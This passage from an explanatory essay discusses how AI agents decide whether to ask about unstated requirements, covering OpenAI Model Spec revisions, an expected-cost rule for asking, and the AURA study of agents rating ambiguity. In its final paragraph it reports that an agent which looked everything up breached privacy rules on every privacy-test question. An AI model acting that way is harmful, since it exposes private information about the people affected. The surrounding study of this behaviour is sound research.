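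OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update added a section about being clear about capabilities and limits, the ability that the sunshade task tests.

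OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the five values that now organise the document's guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also clarifies how models should understand intent and use judgement in unfamiliar situations, and drops most of the detailed style rules. This brings OpenAI's approach somewhat closer to Anthropic's.

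### Reading too literally or assuming too much

Both companies want their models to avoid two opposite mistakes, and a simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess about an unstated requirement is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *q* the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

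*p* × *L* > *q*

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the old documents include something that would take 50 hours to recreate. The expected loss from deleting them is half an hour, far more than the few seconds it takes to answer a question. If the agent instead moves the files to a folder that keeps them for a month, undoing a mistake might take only a minute, so the agent can go ahead without asking. Even a 30 per cent chance of opening the sunroof too far hardly justifies distracting the driver. Asking also has a less obvious drawback, since people who have answered an assistant's questions accept more of its faulty replies.

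The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of *p*, which may be too low or too high. Agents in the phone study seldom suspected a hidden requirement, while some models tested on minimal pairs acted on conditions that didn't apply. The phone study couldn't have revealed much of the second error because all its requests had a hidden requirement.

In *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent makes such an estimate explicitly. Before answering, it rates from 0 to 1 how far the literal answer would fall short of what the person wants to know. "Where is Lin Wei?" gets 0.6, because the asker may want to know whether she is free to talk. A higher rating lets the agent look up more information. On 100 questions in a simulated town, this raised the agent's coverage of unstated needs by only 0.07, with 1 being full coverage. The ratings were a poor guide to how much the lookups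 would help, with a correlation of −0.33.

An agent that looks everything up does not need to make an estimate. On plain factual questions, an agent that always used all eight of its lookups scored 77 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the selective agent, which used 1.4 on average. But some of the information was private. On 30 questions chosen to test privacy, the agent that looked everything up broke the privacy rules every time, and the selective agent never did.
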